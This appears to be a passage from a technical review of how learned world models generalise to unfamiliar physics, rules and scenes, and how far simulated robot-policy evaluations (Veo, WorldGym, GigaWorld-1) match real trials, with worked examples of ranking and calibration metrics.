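Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect planning to transfer better than imitation. Suppose that many tasks share the same dynamics and have different rewards. Every observed transition tells a planner something about all of the tasks, whereas a demonstration helps an imitator only with its own. With K training episodes and a finite set of states, the planner's shortfall on each task shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there are cases where the average shortfall is at least of the order of

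min(H, H|S||C| / K)

where H is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. The theorem lets the planner choose its own exploration and gives it the correct rewards. It also assumes that every task draws its starting states from the same distribution. It therefore explains how knowledge can transfer between goals, but not how a model could predict a layout that exploration never reached.

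In the robot system, the cameras and the vision-language model supply the object's new location, and the world model has to predict what happens when the arm gets there. The robot then observes the real scene again after it acts, a correction that isn't available in a test run entirely inside the world model.

### Good enough for training, but not for testing

A world model can help train a policy that works in new levels even if the model cannot simulate those levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, for example, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) collected a million transitions from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games, including CoinRun, using a mix of expert, mediocre and random play. They trained a video world model on these recordings, trained agents entirely inside it, and tested the agents on new levels of the real games.

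The agents beat every method that learned directly from the recordings, by 17% on CoinRun and up to 48% on the game Jumper. A coin is worth 10 points, so their average CoinRun score of 6.20 means they got the coin in roughly 62% of levels. Much of the gain came from choosing which starting points to practise from. The system gave priority to those where the agent had done better than predicted, a sign that there was more to learn. With random starting points, the CoinRun score was only 5.36, compared with 5.31 for plain imitation.

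This is strong evidence about the policies but weak evidence about the world model, which never had to simulate the new levels. Every imagined rollout started from a recorded frame of a training level and lasted between 5 and 22 steps. The new levels also came from the usual generator. In CoinRun the coin was therefore still at the right end, so a world model that could draw coins only beside the end wall could have trained this agent just as well.

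Training can tolerate errors in the world model because a policy learns from a very large number of rollouts, so some mistakes average out. Short rollouts also leave little time for errors to build up. Most importantly, the policy eventually has to perform in the real game, where anything it learned wrongly shows up in its score. A test, by contrast, uses the model to predict what one particular policy will do from one particular scene, and that prediction is taken as the final result.

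Li and colleagues compared world models with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Agents that used WebShop directly succeeded 30.2% of the time. When agents chose their actions inside one of the world models and the researchers replayed those actions in WebShop, the average success rate was 20.1%. But when the researchers trained a new agent on 1,000 successful episodes, episodes from a world model worked about as well as episodes from WebShop, even though the success labels also came from that model.

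Replaying the actions also shows how much a simulated score can overstate an agent's success. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 97.4% of real episodes and in 100% of episodes inside the world model. When the researchers replayed the actions from those simulated episodes in the real game, only 69.4% of the episodes succeeded.

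## Values and rules the model never saw

Some tests change the physics or the rules of an environment. A tester may want to know how a robot copes with a floor more slippery than any in the recordings, or what a game agent does when lava becomes harmless. A model could in principle predict the slippery floor, because the same physical laws apply to every floor. But if lava burns in every recording, the model has no evidence that it could be harmless. World models have trouble with both changes, and better training should help only with the slippery floor.

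### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

The clearest evidence on unfamiliar values comes from very simple physics. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling as it moves sideways. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had 22 million to 310 million parameters. The researchers trained everything from scratch except a ready-made image compressor, so they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the models had seen.

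They then measured each ball's speed v̂ in the generated video and compared it with the true speed v, averaging over N balls and |T| usable frames:

e = (1 / N|T|) Σ |v − v̂|

For a ball at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 within the training range, which is nearly perfect, since the simulator's own video scored 0.010 on the same measure. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model's was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A still larger model did no better.

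This is a bad result for such an easy task. A ball in uniform motion keeps its speed, so the model only had to continue the motion from the first three frames.

Small gaps within the training range caused fewer problems than large ones. When the training speeds were 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, a ball that started at an intermediate speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those bands. With a narrower gap, the model usually got the speed right. For collisions, Kang and colleagues removed square patches from the grid of starting speeds for the two balls. The model predicted the missing combinations well when training data surrounded them, and badly when they lay beyond the outer edge. A tester who can choose would therefore do better to test a value between familiar ones than one beyond them.

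### Copying the closest example

Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based" because the model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a law. In one experiment, they trained a model only on fast balls moving right. When they then started it with slow balls, the balls sped up. When the training data also included mirrored clips, some slow balls turned round after the opening frames and went left. No law of motion would produce that reversal, but imitation would explain it if the closest training clip showed a ball moving left.

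To find out what counts as close to a training example, the researchers trained models on pairs of attributes and then tested them with the pairings swapped. In all 1,400 test cases, models trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square immediately after the opening frames, and a red square into a ball. Similar comparisons put colour first in priority, then size, velocity and shape. This order may depend on the values chosen, since some comparisons used only two extreme values of the continuous attributes.

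A world model that matches unfamiliar objects to familiar ones by colour could ruin a test for goal misgeneralization, such as Langosco and colleagues' choice between a yellow gem and a red line. If the model had been trained only on yellow lines, it might turn the gem into a yellow line as soon as the rollout began. The agent would then head for a yellow line, as in training, and the tester could not tell whether it was following colour or shape.

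The same study had more encouraging results for new combinations. Its second simulator dropped a red ball among four objects chosen from eight types, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers held out 10 sets for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong. On the held-out sets, the share of abnormal videos fell from 67% after training on 6 sets to 18% after 30 and 10% after 60, while on familiar sets it stayed at 2–3%. The first 6 sets already included every pairing of object types, so covering all the pairs was not enough. Each set came with 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity grew together, but the low error on familiar sets suggests that the smaller training data lacked variety.

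### Do current video models respond to gravity?

Kang and colleagues used small models and toy scenes, so larger models trained on real video might have learned more general laws. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent image-to-video models on 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a book sliding into a can. The prompts specified friction, starting speed and gravity, which ranged from 1.62 m/s², as on the Moon, to 24 m/s².

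To measure the gravity in a generated video, the researchers replayed the same scene in a physics simulator with many different values and looked for the best match:

θ̂ = argmin L(θ)

L(θ) is the mismatch between the objects' tracked positions in the video and their positions in a replay that uses the value θ and keeps everything else fixed. For each property, the table compares the best model with the simulator's own video.

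| Property | Error on simulator's video | Lowest error among ten models |
|---|---|---|
| **Gravity** | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| **Friction** | 1.4% | 68.7% |
| **Starting speed** | 1.1% | 53.5% |

Some of this error comes from videos in which hardly anything moved, because the researchers counted any result they could not measure as a 100% error. But the models also failed to follow changes in the prompt. Within a scene, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for the simulator's video. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, the motion produced by the model with the lowest gravity error best fitted 11.8 m/s², stronger than gravity on Earth.

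A model could fail this test and still be able to generate moonlike motion. Captions on ordinary videos rarely state gravity in metres per second squared, so a model may never have learned what the number means. Even so, a tester cannot set the gravity in such a model by typing a new value.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of settings on either side of a threshold where the outcome changes. In one scene, only the faster of two books knocks a can onto a shelf. With prompts that could include the expected outcome, the best model got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the cases that could be judged. The ten models scored between 0% and 12.0% when the prompts left the outcomes out. Some of the apparent success may therefore have come from outcomes described in the prompts. The same problem could arise in a policy test if a planner writes the captions.

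Simulations often produced the correct outcome with the wrong gravity. Of 2,385 gravity measurements paired with an outcome check, 929 had a large gravity error but a correct outcome, while only 48 had a small error and a wrong outcome. A tester who checks only whether the can fell could easily trust a simulation with the wrong gravity.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on simulated videos of 16 interaction types and gave it a separate encoder for the numbers in the prompt. On four types left out of training, gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. Those four types introduced no new objects or ranges of values, so the improvement shows that models can recombine familiar values with new interactions. It does not contradict Kang and colleagues' result for values outside the training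 range.

In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) report more benefit from scale. They tested whether 13 open video models assigned real videos a lower probability when played backwards, and whether the effect was stronger for events with a clear cause, such as a hammer breaking a vase. Larger and newer models generally did better, though people remained well ahead. Some models could tell forward from reversed video but did no better when the video showed cause and effect. The test covers only familiar causes, so a high score would not mean that a model could simulate a world with different ones.

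### Supplying gravity as an input

Instead of relying on a text prompt, a designer can build the changing property into the model. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, did this with DreamerV3. They added a value c, such as gravity or the length of a pole, to the model's memory update:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)

The image decoder, the reward and continuation predictors, and the policy also receive c. The researchers trained agents on 100 values from a limited range, then tested them on values inside and outside that range. The table gives results for agents working from images. In one task the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in the other it makes a two-legged figure walk with stronger or weaker motors. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as an expert trained for that setting, and 0 means it did as well as a random policy.

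| Training | Pole length, inside range | Pole length, outside | Motor strength, inside range | Motor strength, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One standard value** | 0.677 | 0.059 | 0.959 | 0.461 |
| **Varied, value hidden** | 1.000 | 0.169 | 0.947 | 0.571 |
| **Varied, value added to the image input** | 1.000 | 0.210 | 0.983 | 0.635 |
| **Varied, value supplied throughout** | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.994 | 0.623 |

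Varying the property in training and supplying its value both helped, but every agent did much worse outside the range. These scores measure policies, so they are only indirect evidence about the world model's predictions. In the pole task, an agent trained with a single value of gravity still scored 0.938 with gravity outside the range, probably because balancing the pole depends little on gravity.

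The model's pictures are more informative for policy testing. Prasanna and colleagues tested two versions of the model on a pole longer than any in training. The version that received the length only with the image drew the longest pole from training. The version that received the length throughout tried to add pixels to the top. A tester using the first version would think the policy was handling a very long pole when it was handling one of a length seen in training.

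Supplying c throughout also lets a tester start from one recorded scene and run it under two values of gravity without changing anything else in the input. A typed prompt cannot guarantee that nothing else changes. The published evidence that the model keeps the scene and the property separate is a few example images, so testers would need to check this separation for each use.

When the value is unknown, the model can try to infer it. Röder and colleagues trained an extra encoder to do this on a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in the tests. Scores were 0.92–0.95 inside the training ranges of gravity and string length, but only 0.14–0.37 outside them. On the walking task, scores outside the training range were still 0.7–0.78, but the tests didn't take motor strength as far beyond that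 range.

On the ball-and-cup task, agents that inferred the property did better outside the training range than agents that received its true value. With state measurements as input, the best inferring agent scored 0.372, while two agents that received the value scored 0.227 and 0.278. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents may overfit to the exact values in training. On the walking task with images, however, an agent that received the value did slightly better.

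Inference needs recent observations from the changed environment, which a purely imagined configuration does not provide. A tester could film a short clip, but the clip might not settle the matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a block sliding to a stop on a level surface. Its acceleration is

a = −μg

where μ is friction and g is gravity. The clip reveals only the product of the two. A slippery floor and weak gravity would look identical until something fell.

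### Lava that stops burning

A world model can fail to learn a changed rule even when it keeps training. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small grid worlds and then changed the rules without warning. DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer model, eventually adapted when a different key opened the door and when safe lava became deadly, but it did not adapt when deadly lava became safe, even after 2.5 million further steps.

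The researchers' explanation is convincing. The agent had learned a longer route around the lava that still worked, so it never stepped on the lava and the world model received no evidence that the rule had changed. Imagined rollouts continued to show harm, and training the policy on them did not encourage it to try the shortcut. When safe lava became deadly, by contrast, the agent's usual route crossed the lava and gave the world model evidence of the change.

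Every rule change poses the same problem for a frozen world model as the safe lava. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) gives a larger example from economics. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are systems of equations that describe how households, firms and governments respond to one another and to shocks. Xu used them to generate data under one government policy, trained neural networks to predict the next state of the economy, and then changed the policy.

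On familiar data, the networks' normalized errors were about 0.004 to 0.08. In one economy, a change to the rule for government spending raised the errors of the three most flexible networks to between 2.4 and 2.9. In three other economies, where a new policy kept the economy within a narrower range of states instead of pushing it into new ones, errors after the change were only about 0.16 to 0.28. Much of the error after a rule change can therefore come from the unfamiliar states it leads to.

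Training the same networks on a wider range of states and policies cut the three large errors to between 0.11 and 0.30. Xu states that this wider range included the test policies, so the networks were no longer extrapolating. They were standard networks, not Dreamer or Genie models, and predicted one step at a time.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Patterns that hold under one policy may break under another. If the next state is G(x, π(x), ε), where x is the current state, π the policy and ε a random shock, a model fitted to data from one policy may learn only the combined effect of G and π. A world model that takes actions as a separate input can avoid this by learning G and accepting any π. But if people in the environment anticipate what the policy will do, G changes when the policy does. A robot's world model might predict pedestrians well when the robot is cautious but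 badly when it is reckless, because pedestrians would have learned to keep away from a reckless robot.

### Why a missing rule has to be supplied

No model can infer a rule that is absent from its training data, its prompt and its context. Someone has to supply it. To see why, let D stand for everything the model has received, and suppose that two versions of a game are equally consistent with D. Touching lava leads to outcome y₀ in one version and y₁ in the other. The model's probabilities depend only on D, so they are the same in both versions, and

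q(y₀ | D) + q(y₁ | D) ≤ 1

The more probability the model gives to the right answer in one version, the less it can give to the right answer in the other. A larger network or a better training method cannot remove this limit.

Background knowledge can make one guess more sensible than another. A preference for simple laws would have helped Kang and colleagues' models with unfamiliar speeds, because the same law held outside the training range. But that preference would also favour the old rule about lava. A model trained on internet video may also have seen footage from the Moon, in which case its data already includes low gravity and the prompt only has to select it.

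A rule change that affects only the score needs no new prediction if the trained policy does not observe its reward and no longer learns. For example, making a coin subtract 10 points will not change what the policy does, so a tester can run the ordinary simulation and score it under the new rule afterwards.

### What gameplay video leaves open

Recordings omit many rules about what would happen, even when the game never changes. To study these rules, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiverse Mechanica*, built a fantasy combat game where a warrior with a light weapon may carry a shield and one with a heavy weapon may not. Ordinary recordings show how often shields block attacks, but not what would happen if someone gave a shield to a warrior with a heavy weapon. They also don't show counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a particular injured warrior would have escaped harm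 with a shield if everything else in that fight had been the same.

Ness and colleagues define a game mechanic by such comparisons. For example, one part of the shield rule compares the damage D when a block B succeeds and when it fails, given that the warrior has a shield (S = 1):

P(D_{B=1} = 0, D_{B=0} = 1 | S = 1) ≥ ε

With some positive probability ε, the same fight would end without damage if the block succeeded and with damage if it failed. The game can generate both versions from the same random seed, so any difference between them comes from the block. The researchers argue that one cannot identify such mechanics from gameplay video alone without strong assumptions.

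Their attempt to teach these comparisons to a model is only a first step. They fine-tuned an image generator on paired single frames, with a penalty when the two images in a pair implied different random seeds. The full method reduced the difference between the implied seeds, its own measure of consistency, from 0.793 to 0.092. But the generated images' similarity to the game's true counterfactual images fell from 0.358 to 0.196 on a standard score. The method also relied on a game engine to produce the pairs.

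An agent that can explore can also learn what its training data left out by trying things. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, then faces a new challenge that requires it to predict, plan or detect a change. Because exploration carries no reward, the agent isn't penalized for testing harmful actions, such as stepping on lava.

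The questions, such as whether a state is reachable or what an intervention would do, concern the whole environment, so accurate predictions along one set of recorded paths may not answer them. In the study, 517 people substantially outperformed five of the frontier models then available. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs. However, someone testing a robot in a dangerous kitchen may want to avoid exploration.

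### World models written as programs

A rule that has to come from outside is easier to add to a model that stores its rules explicitly. Balloch and colleagues built a world model called WorldCloner from explicit rules, each with a condition on the state, an action and an effect. For example, one rule might be that if the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door unlocks. A tester could change "yellow" to "blue" without changing any other rule, whereas in a neural network no single weight corresponds to the colour of the key.

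WorldCloner learns its rules from experience. If an outcome matches an existing rule's effect but occurs in a new place, it widens the rule's condition to include that place. If the outcome contradicts a rule, it splits the condition and adds a new rule for the exception. Either change takes only one observation. WorldCloner adapted to the safe lava in about 83,000 steps, compared with 139,000 for an agent without a world model. Editable rules do not help an agent discover that a rule needs editing, though, and both agents took more than 25,000 steps to react at all.

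Language models can now write more complete simulators. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse et al., 2026) presents Pinductor, which starts from a task description and ten recorded episodes. A language model writes code for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. Pinductor then samples possible hidden states, runs the recorded actions through the code and compares the predicted observations with the real ones. The language model uses the resulting score and a list of the worst mismatches to revise the code. On small grid worlds and puzzles, Pinductor was up to 330 times more sample-efficient than DreamerV3.

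The language model needs fewer examples because it can already guess, for instance, that keys open doors. The same knowledge could lead it to write a program in which lava burns when lava is harmless in the actual environment, and ten episodes that avoid the lava would not correct the error. Unlike with a neural network, a tester can read the program, find the line about lava and change it.

Programs need a description of the environment, which limits where this works. WorldCloner needs a list of objects with their types, colours and positions, and Pinductor needs a similar description of what a state can contain. Pinductor also performs worse as Six and colleagues withhold information about what things mean. Rules are fairly easy to write for keys and doors but much harder for broken glass under a cloth, where the outcome depends on shapes and forces that nobody has listed.

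An explicit model can also make large errors. Xu tested a simplified version of the economic equations that was accurate only near the economy's normal state. Under extreme shocks, its error was about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for an ordinary neural network. The simplified equations had the right structure, but the approximation was inaccurate under those shocks.

A policy that works from camera images cannot run on a list of objects, so either a conventional renderer or a learned video model has to turn the program's state into pictures. A video model would bring back some of the earlier problems, since it might redraw an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. But the program would still hold the correct state, so a tester could check each frame against it and discard rollouts with mismatches.

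## Whether simulated results match real ones under shifted conditions

A tester needs to know whether a policy that fails in a simulation would also fail in the real environment. Testers can check this directly by running the same policies in both and comparing the results. Until December 2025, most such comparisons in robotics used scenes much like the training data. That month, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* added scenes that the researchers had deliberately changed.

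### Building the same scene twice

The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2 on recordings of robots handling objects. The model takes a picture of a scene and a sequence of future robot poses, and predicts the video frames that follow. The robot, a two-armed ALOHA 2, has one camera overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single image.

To change a scene, the researchers gave an image editor the overhead picture and a written description of the change, such as adding a pink brush. A second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 then generated the other three views to match. The policy used those four pictures and an instruction to choose its next second of movement, the world model predicted what the cameras would show, and the policy chose again. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

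The policies were eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They attempted five tasks in ordinary scenes, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The team prepared 80 pairs of scenes and instructions. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language.

Five of the checkpoints also faced four kinds of change:

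- a red, green or blue cloth as the background
- a small soft toy as a distraction, 3 to 4 inches long
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches long
- an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a toy elephant or a blue teacup, with the instruction changed to match

The researchers then recreated the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and ran the same policies there. The whole study includes more than 1,600 real trials.

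The toys and other objects were new to the policies, but Veo's original training videos very probably included soft toys and teacups. The study is therefore weak evidence about objects that are also new to the world model.

### What the simulation predicted

In ordinary scenes, the simulation ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and simulated success rates rose roughly in line with real ones.

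The team took the checkpoint that performed best in ordinary scenes and simulated how it would perform in altered ones. The simulation predicted that distracting toys would hurt performance least, a new background more, and a new object most. Real trials supported this prediction. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, which measures ordering errors and is 0 when there are none, was 0.06.

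These two figures compare kinds of change for one policy, not different policies, and are calculated from very few points. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would correlate at 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

The team also compared the five checkpoints under each change. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for backgrounds and distracting toys. With new objects, every checkpoint had a low success rate, so there was little difference between them to detect. This is unfortunate because, of the four changes, new objects come closest to testing for goal misgeneralization.

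The simulated videos suggest why the strongest checkpoint failed with new objects. In a significant portion of the failures, it moved toward a more familiar object instead. For example, it approached the banana when told to move the brush. The real trials confirmed that new objects were hard for it, but the team does not report how many times the real robot made the same mistake.

The team confirmed particular failures in its hazard scenes. It generated pairs of images and requests, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep the ambiguous pairs that contained a hazard and required both the image and the request to judge what was safe. It left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without running the policy.

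In one simulated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers staged both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same unsafe way. This is strong evidence that the method can find real hazards, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it raises false alarms.

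The simulation made visible errors. Contact with small objects was difficult to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Simulated success rates were lower than real ones in both ordinary and altered scenes. Eight-second rollouts are too short for many household tasks, and the team describes consistent rollouts of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

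### Ranking and calibration

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) penalizes a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order, and penalizes it more when the policies differ greatly in reality. Suppose there are *n* policies, and R_i is the real success rate of policy *i*. For each pair, define

V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The MMRV takes the worst violation for each policy and averages these:

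MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

The table applies this to three invented policies and two invented simulators.

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| **Policy B** | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| **Policy C** | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| **MMRV** | | 0.067 | 0 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 0.65 | 1 |
| **Average gap to real rate** | | 23 points | 57 points |

Simulator 1 ranks C above B, although B's true success rate is 10 points higher. The worst ranking violation is therefore 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.10 for C, and the average is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. Simulator 2 ranks all three correctly, and its success rates correlate perfectly with the true ones, but they are only a tenth as high.

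Simulator 2 would be good for choosing the best of several checkpoints but useless for deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to deploy, because that decision depends on calibration, meaning how close the simulated rates are to the real ones.

### Why a correct ranking does not confirm a failure

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and match their real success rates, yet still be wrong about which scenes a policy fails in. Suppose a policy tries ten scenes and fails in scenes 1 to 4 in reality but in scenes 5 to 8 in simulation. Its success rate is 60% in both cases, but none of the simulated failures happens in reality. If the other policies' simulated and real success rates also match, the MMRV is 0.

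More generally, let *f* be the real failure rate over a set of scenes and *g* the simulated one. The share of simulated failures that coincide with real failures can be anywhere from

max(0, f + g − 1) / g to min(f, g) / g

When the simulated and real failure rates are both 40%, anywhere from 0 to 100% of the simulated failures could coincide with real ones. When both rates are 90%, at least 89% must coincide. The Veo study's tests with new objects may be closer to the second case, because all the checkpoints did badly in them. But two failures in the same scene may still have different causes. For example, the real robot might drop the brush, while the simulated one reaches for the banana.

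The Gemini Robotics Team started the real and simulated runs from the same 80 pairings, so it could have measured the overlap in ordinary scenes, but its two measures of agreement compare only success rates. According to Reka's *WorldModelGym*, researchers across the field also rarely test directly whether the same actions lead to similar trajectories in the model and in reality, although most uses of world models assume that they do.

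### A policy with shaky hands

Ranking can also become unreliable when the policies under test behave in new ways. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video world model on several robot datasets and on recordings of a policy called OpenVLA. They compared OpenVLA's success in the world model, which GPT-4o judged from the generated videos, with its success in LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator. They added random noise to the policy's actions to create unfamiliar behaviour.

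| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial** | 91% | 69% |
| **OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object** | 72% | 56% |
| **OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal** | 56% | 28% |
| **OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long** | 47% | 16% |
| **Noise level 0.1, all tasks** | 9% | 50% |
| **Noise level 0.2, all tasks** | 6% | 28% |
| **Noise level 0.5, all tasks** | 0% | 12% |

The world model underrated the familiar policy on all four groups of tasks but overrated it at every level of noise. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to hallucinate success when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

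They also conclude that the world model preserved the ranking. This is true among the three noisy policies, but not when the original policy is included. If the four groups of tasks are weighted equally, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The policy with the least noise succeeds only 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the world model, so the world model ranks it above the original. The MMRV for all four policies would be about 0.29. The margins of error are large enough that the reversal could be due to chance, but even a tie between these two policies would be a serious error.

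The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also makes the general point that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulation.

The published version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), has a new name and a new main experiment, and its abstract no longer mentions the two opposite errors. The researchers started the world model from photographs of real robot scenes and compared the simulated results with real success rates. They report that the two are highly correlated and that rankings hold across policy versions, sizes and checkpoints.

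Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the published paper, gives the figures for 17 tasks that were absent from the policies' main training dataset:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulated success with unfamiliar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RT-1-X** | 18.5% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| **Octo** | 20.0% | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| **OpenVLA** | 70.6% | 67.4% | 39.4% |

The overall rates differ by only about 3 points. But errors on individual tasks can cancel out in these averages, and the correlation across tasks was a more modest 0.78. None of the three policies had artificial noise added, so the new result does not contradict the old one.

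The last column gives predictions for altered scenes, where the order of RT-1-X and Octo is reversed. Only real trials with the same distractors could show whether that reversal is right. Real trials are also needed to test the finding that OpenVLA could not reliably tell a carrot from an orange by shape and succeeded consistently only when the carrot was red. This resembles the maze agents that followed colour instead of shape. But a world model can also confuse shapes, so the error could come from the generated frames as well as from the policy.

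The scoring method could hide such errors too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the 17-task test in five world models and, following WorldGym's released code, shows the judge only the first, middle and last frames. Those frames may show the carrot on the plate but could easily omit the robot first reaching for something else.

### Weak policies overrated, strong ones underrated

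In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of error among ordinary policies doing familiar tasks. Their world model moves existing parts of a scene according to their predicted motion and redraws only what has changed. They tested four versions of RT-1, a policy for a one-armed robot, on opening and closing drawers. They ran each policy 36 times in simulation, for up to 113 steps per run, and a person checked whether the drawer ended up in the right position.

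| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Begin** | 0.0% | 13.9% | +13.9 |
| **RT-1-X** | 63.0% | 55.6% | −7.4 |
| **RT-1 15%** | 79.7% | 58.3% | −21.4 |
| **Converged** | 87.1% | 69.4% | −17.7 |

The simulated results put the policies in the right order, so the MMRV is 0. But in simulation, third-place RT-1-X succeeded in 20 of 36 runs and the second-place policy in 21, although their real success rates are almost 17 percentage points apart.

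The average gap to the real rates was 15.1 points, compared with 20.6 for WorldGym and 42.1 for DriftWorld, one of the models in AnyGoal, on the same test. In WorldGym's own evaluation, its gap was much smaller, at about 3 points. Part of the reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues measured the gap separately for opening and closing, so opposite errors could not cancel. The policies and scoring were also different. A tester therefore can't apply a calibration figure from one set of tasks to another.

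The real rates came from separate physical trials by other researchers, so some of the gap could come from differences between those trials and the simulated starting scenes. The data also cannot be used to check whether any individual simulated run had the right outcome.

### Failures that depend on contact

*GigaWorld-1* (July 2026) comes closer to checking individual runs. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recorded robot runs across eight tasks, about half with a human operator and half with a policy. People compared simulated episodes with the corresponding real ones and gave each a score:

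- **3:** right outcome and good video
- **2:** right outcome but flawed video
- **1:** wrong outcome but good video
- **0:** wrong outcome and badly flawed video

Entrants in a public competition supplied the world models, so the researchers could check which automatic measures of video quality correlated with the human score. The measure of whether the main objects stayed recognizable had a correlation of 0.88. The measure of background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45, because a model that shows a still picture whatever the action has a perfectly steady background. A vision-language model's rating of physical interaction was not useful either, with a correlation of −0.11.

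The researchers also trained a vision-language model to assign the four-level score. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. They call this near-perfect agreement, but scores of 1 and 2 count as within one level, even though 1 means a wrong outcome and 2 means a right one.

In the final test, policies controlled simulated robots in four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. The competition models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible but did not show poor actions leading to failure. GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones, though too high on some subtasks and too low on others. The researchers still list video models' optimistic bias on contact-sensitive failures as an unsolved problem.

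Contact could plausibly produce this bias. Whether a gripper picks up a banana can depend on a few millimetres that barely show on camera. If most recordings of a gripper closing near a banana show it being picked up, a model that cannot distinguish successful from failed attempts will tend to show a successful grasp.

A model that responds weakly to actions would have the same bias, because it tends to show whatever usually happened in its training data. GigaWorld-1 reports that when one video model received actions through cross-attention, a standard way of adding extra information, the arm in its video followed the correct path hardly better than with no actions (0.162 against 0.158, where 1 would be a perfect match). Drawing the planned movement as an image aligned with the video raised the score to 0.353.

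The researchers also tested GigaWorld-1 less thoroughly in altered scenes than in ordinary ones. They show selected examples of it handling new container colours, foods and table surfaces, and correctly simulating a spill, but give no success rates for these.

### Why the errors point in different directions

A simple calculation explains how one simulator can be both too lenient and too harsh. Let *r* be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the simulation turns a real failure into a success with probability α, and a real success into a failure with probability β. The simulated success rate is then

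s = r(1 − β) + (1 − r)α

and the error is

s − r = α(1 − r) − βr

Suppose a simulation shows a fraction α of real failures as successes and a fraction β of real successes as failures. It can then overrate but not underrate a policy that always fails, and the reverse holds for a policy that always succeeds. The two errors cancel when the policy's real success rate r equals α / (α + β).

This fits Gao and colleagues' results fairly well. Using the policy that never succeeds in reality, we can estimate α at about 0.14, and the best policy then gives a β of about 0.22. With these values, the formula predicts 54% for RT-1-X and 65% for RT-1 15%, compared with the observed 56% and 58%. Policies with a real success rate below about 38% would be overrated. The noisy policies in the first WorldGym study had real success rates of 9% or less, so we should expect some overestimation there even if noise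 had no special effect.

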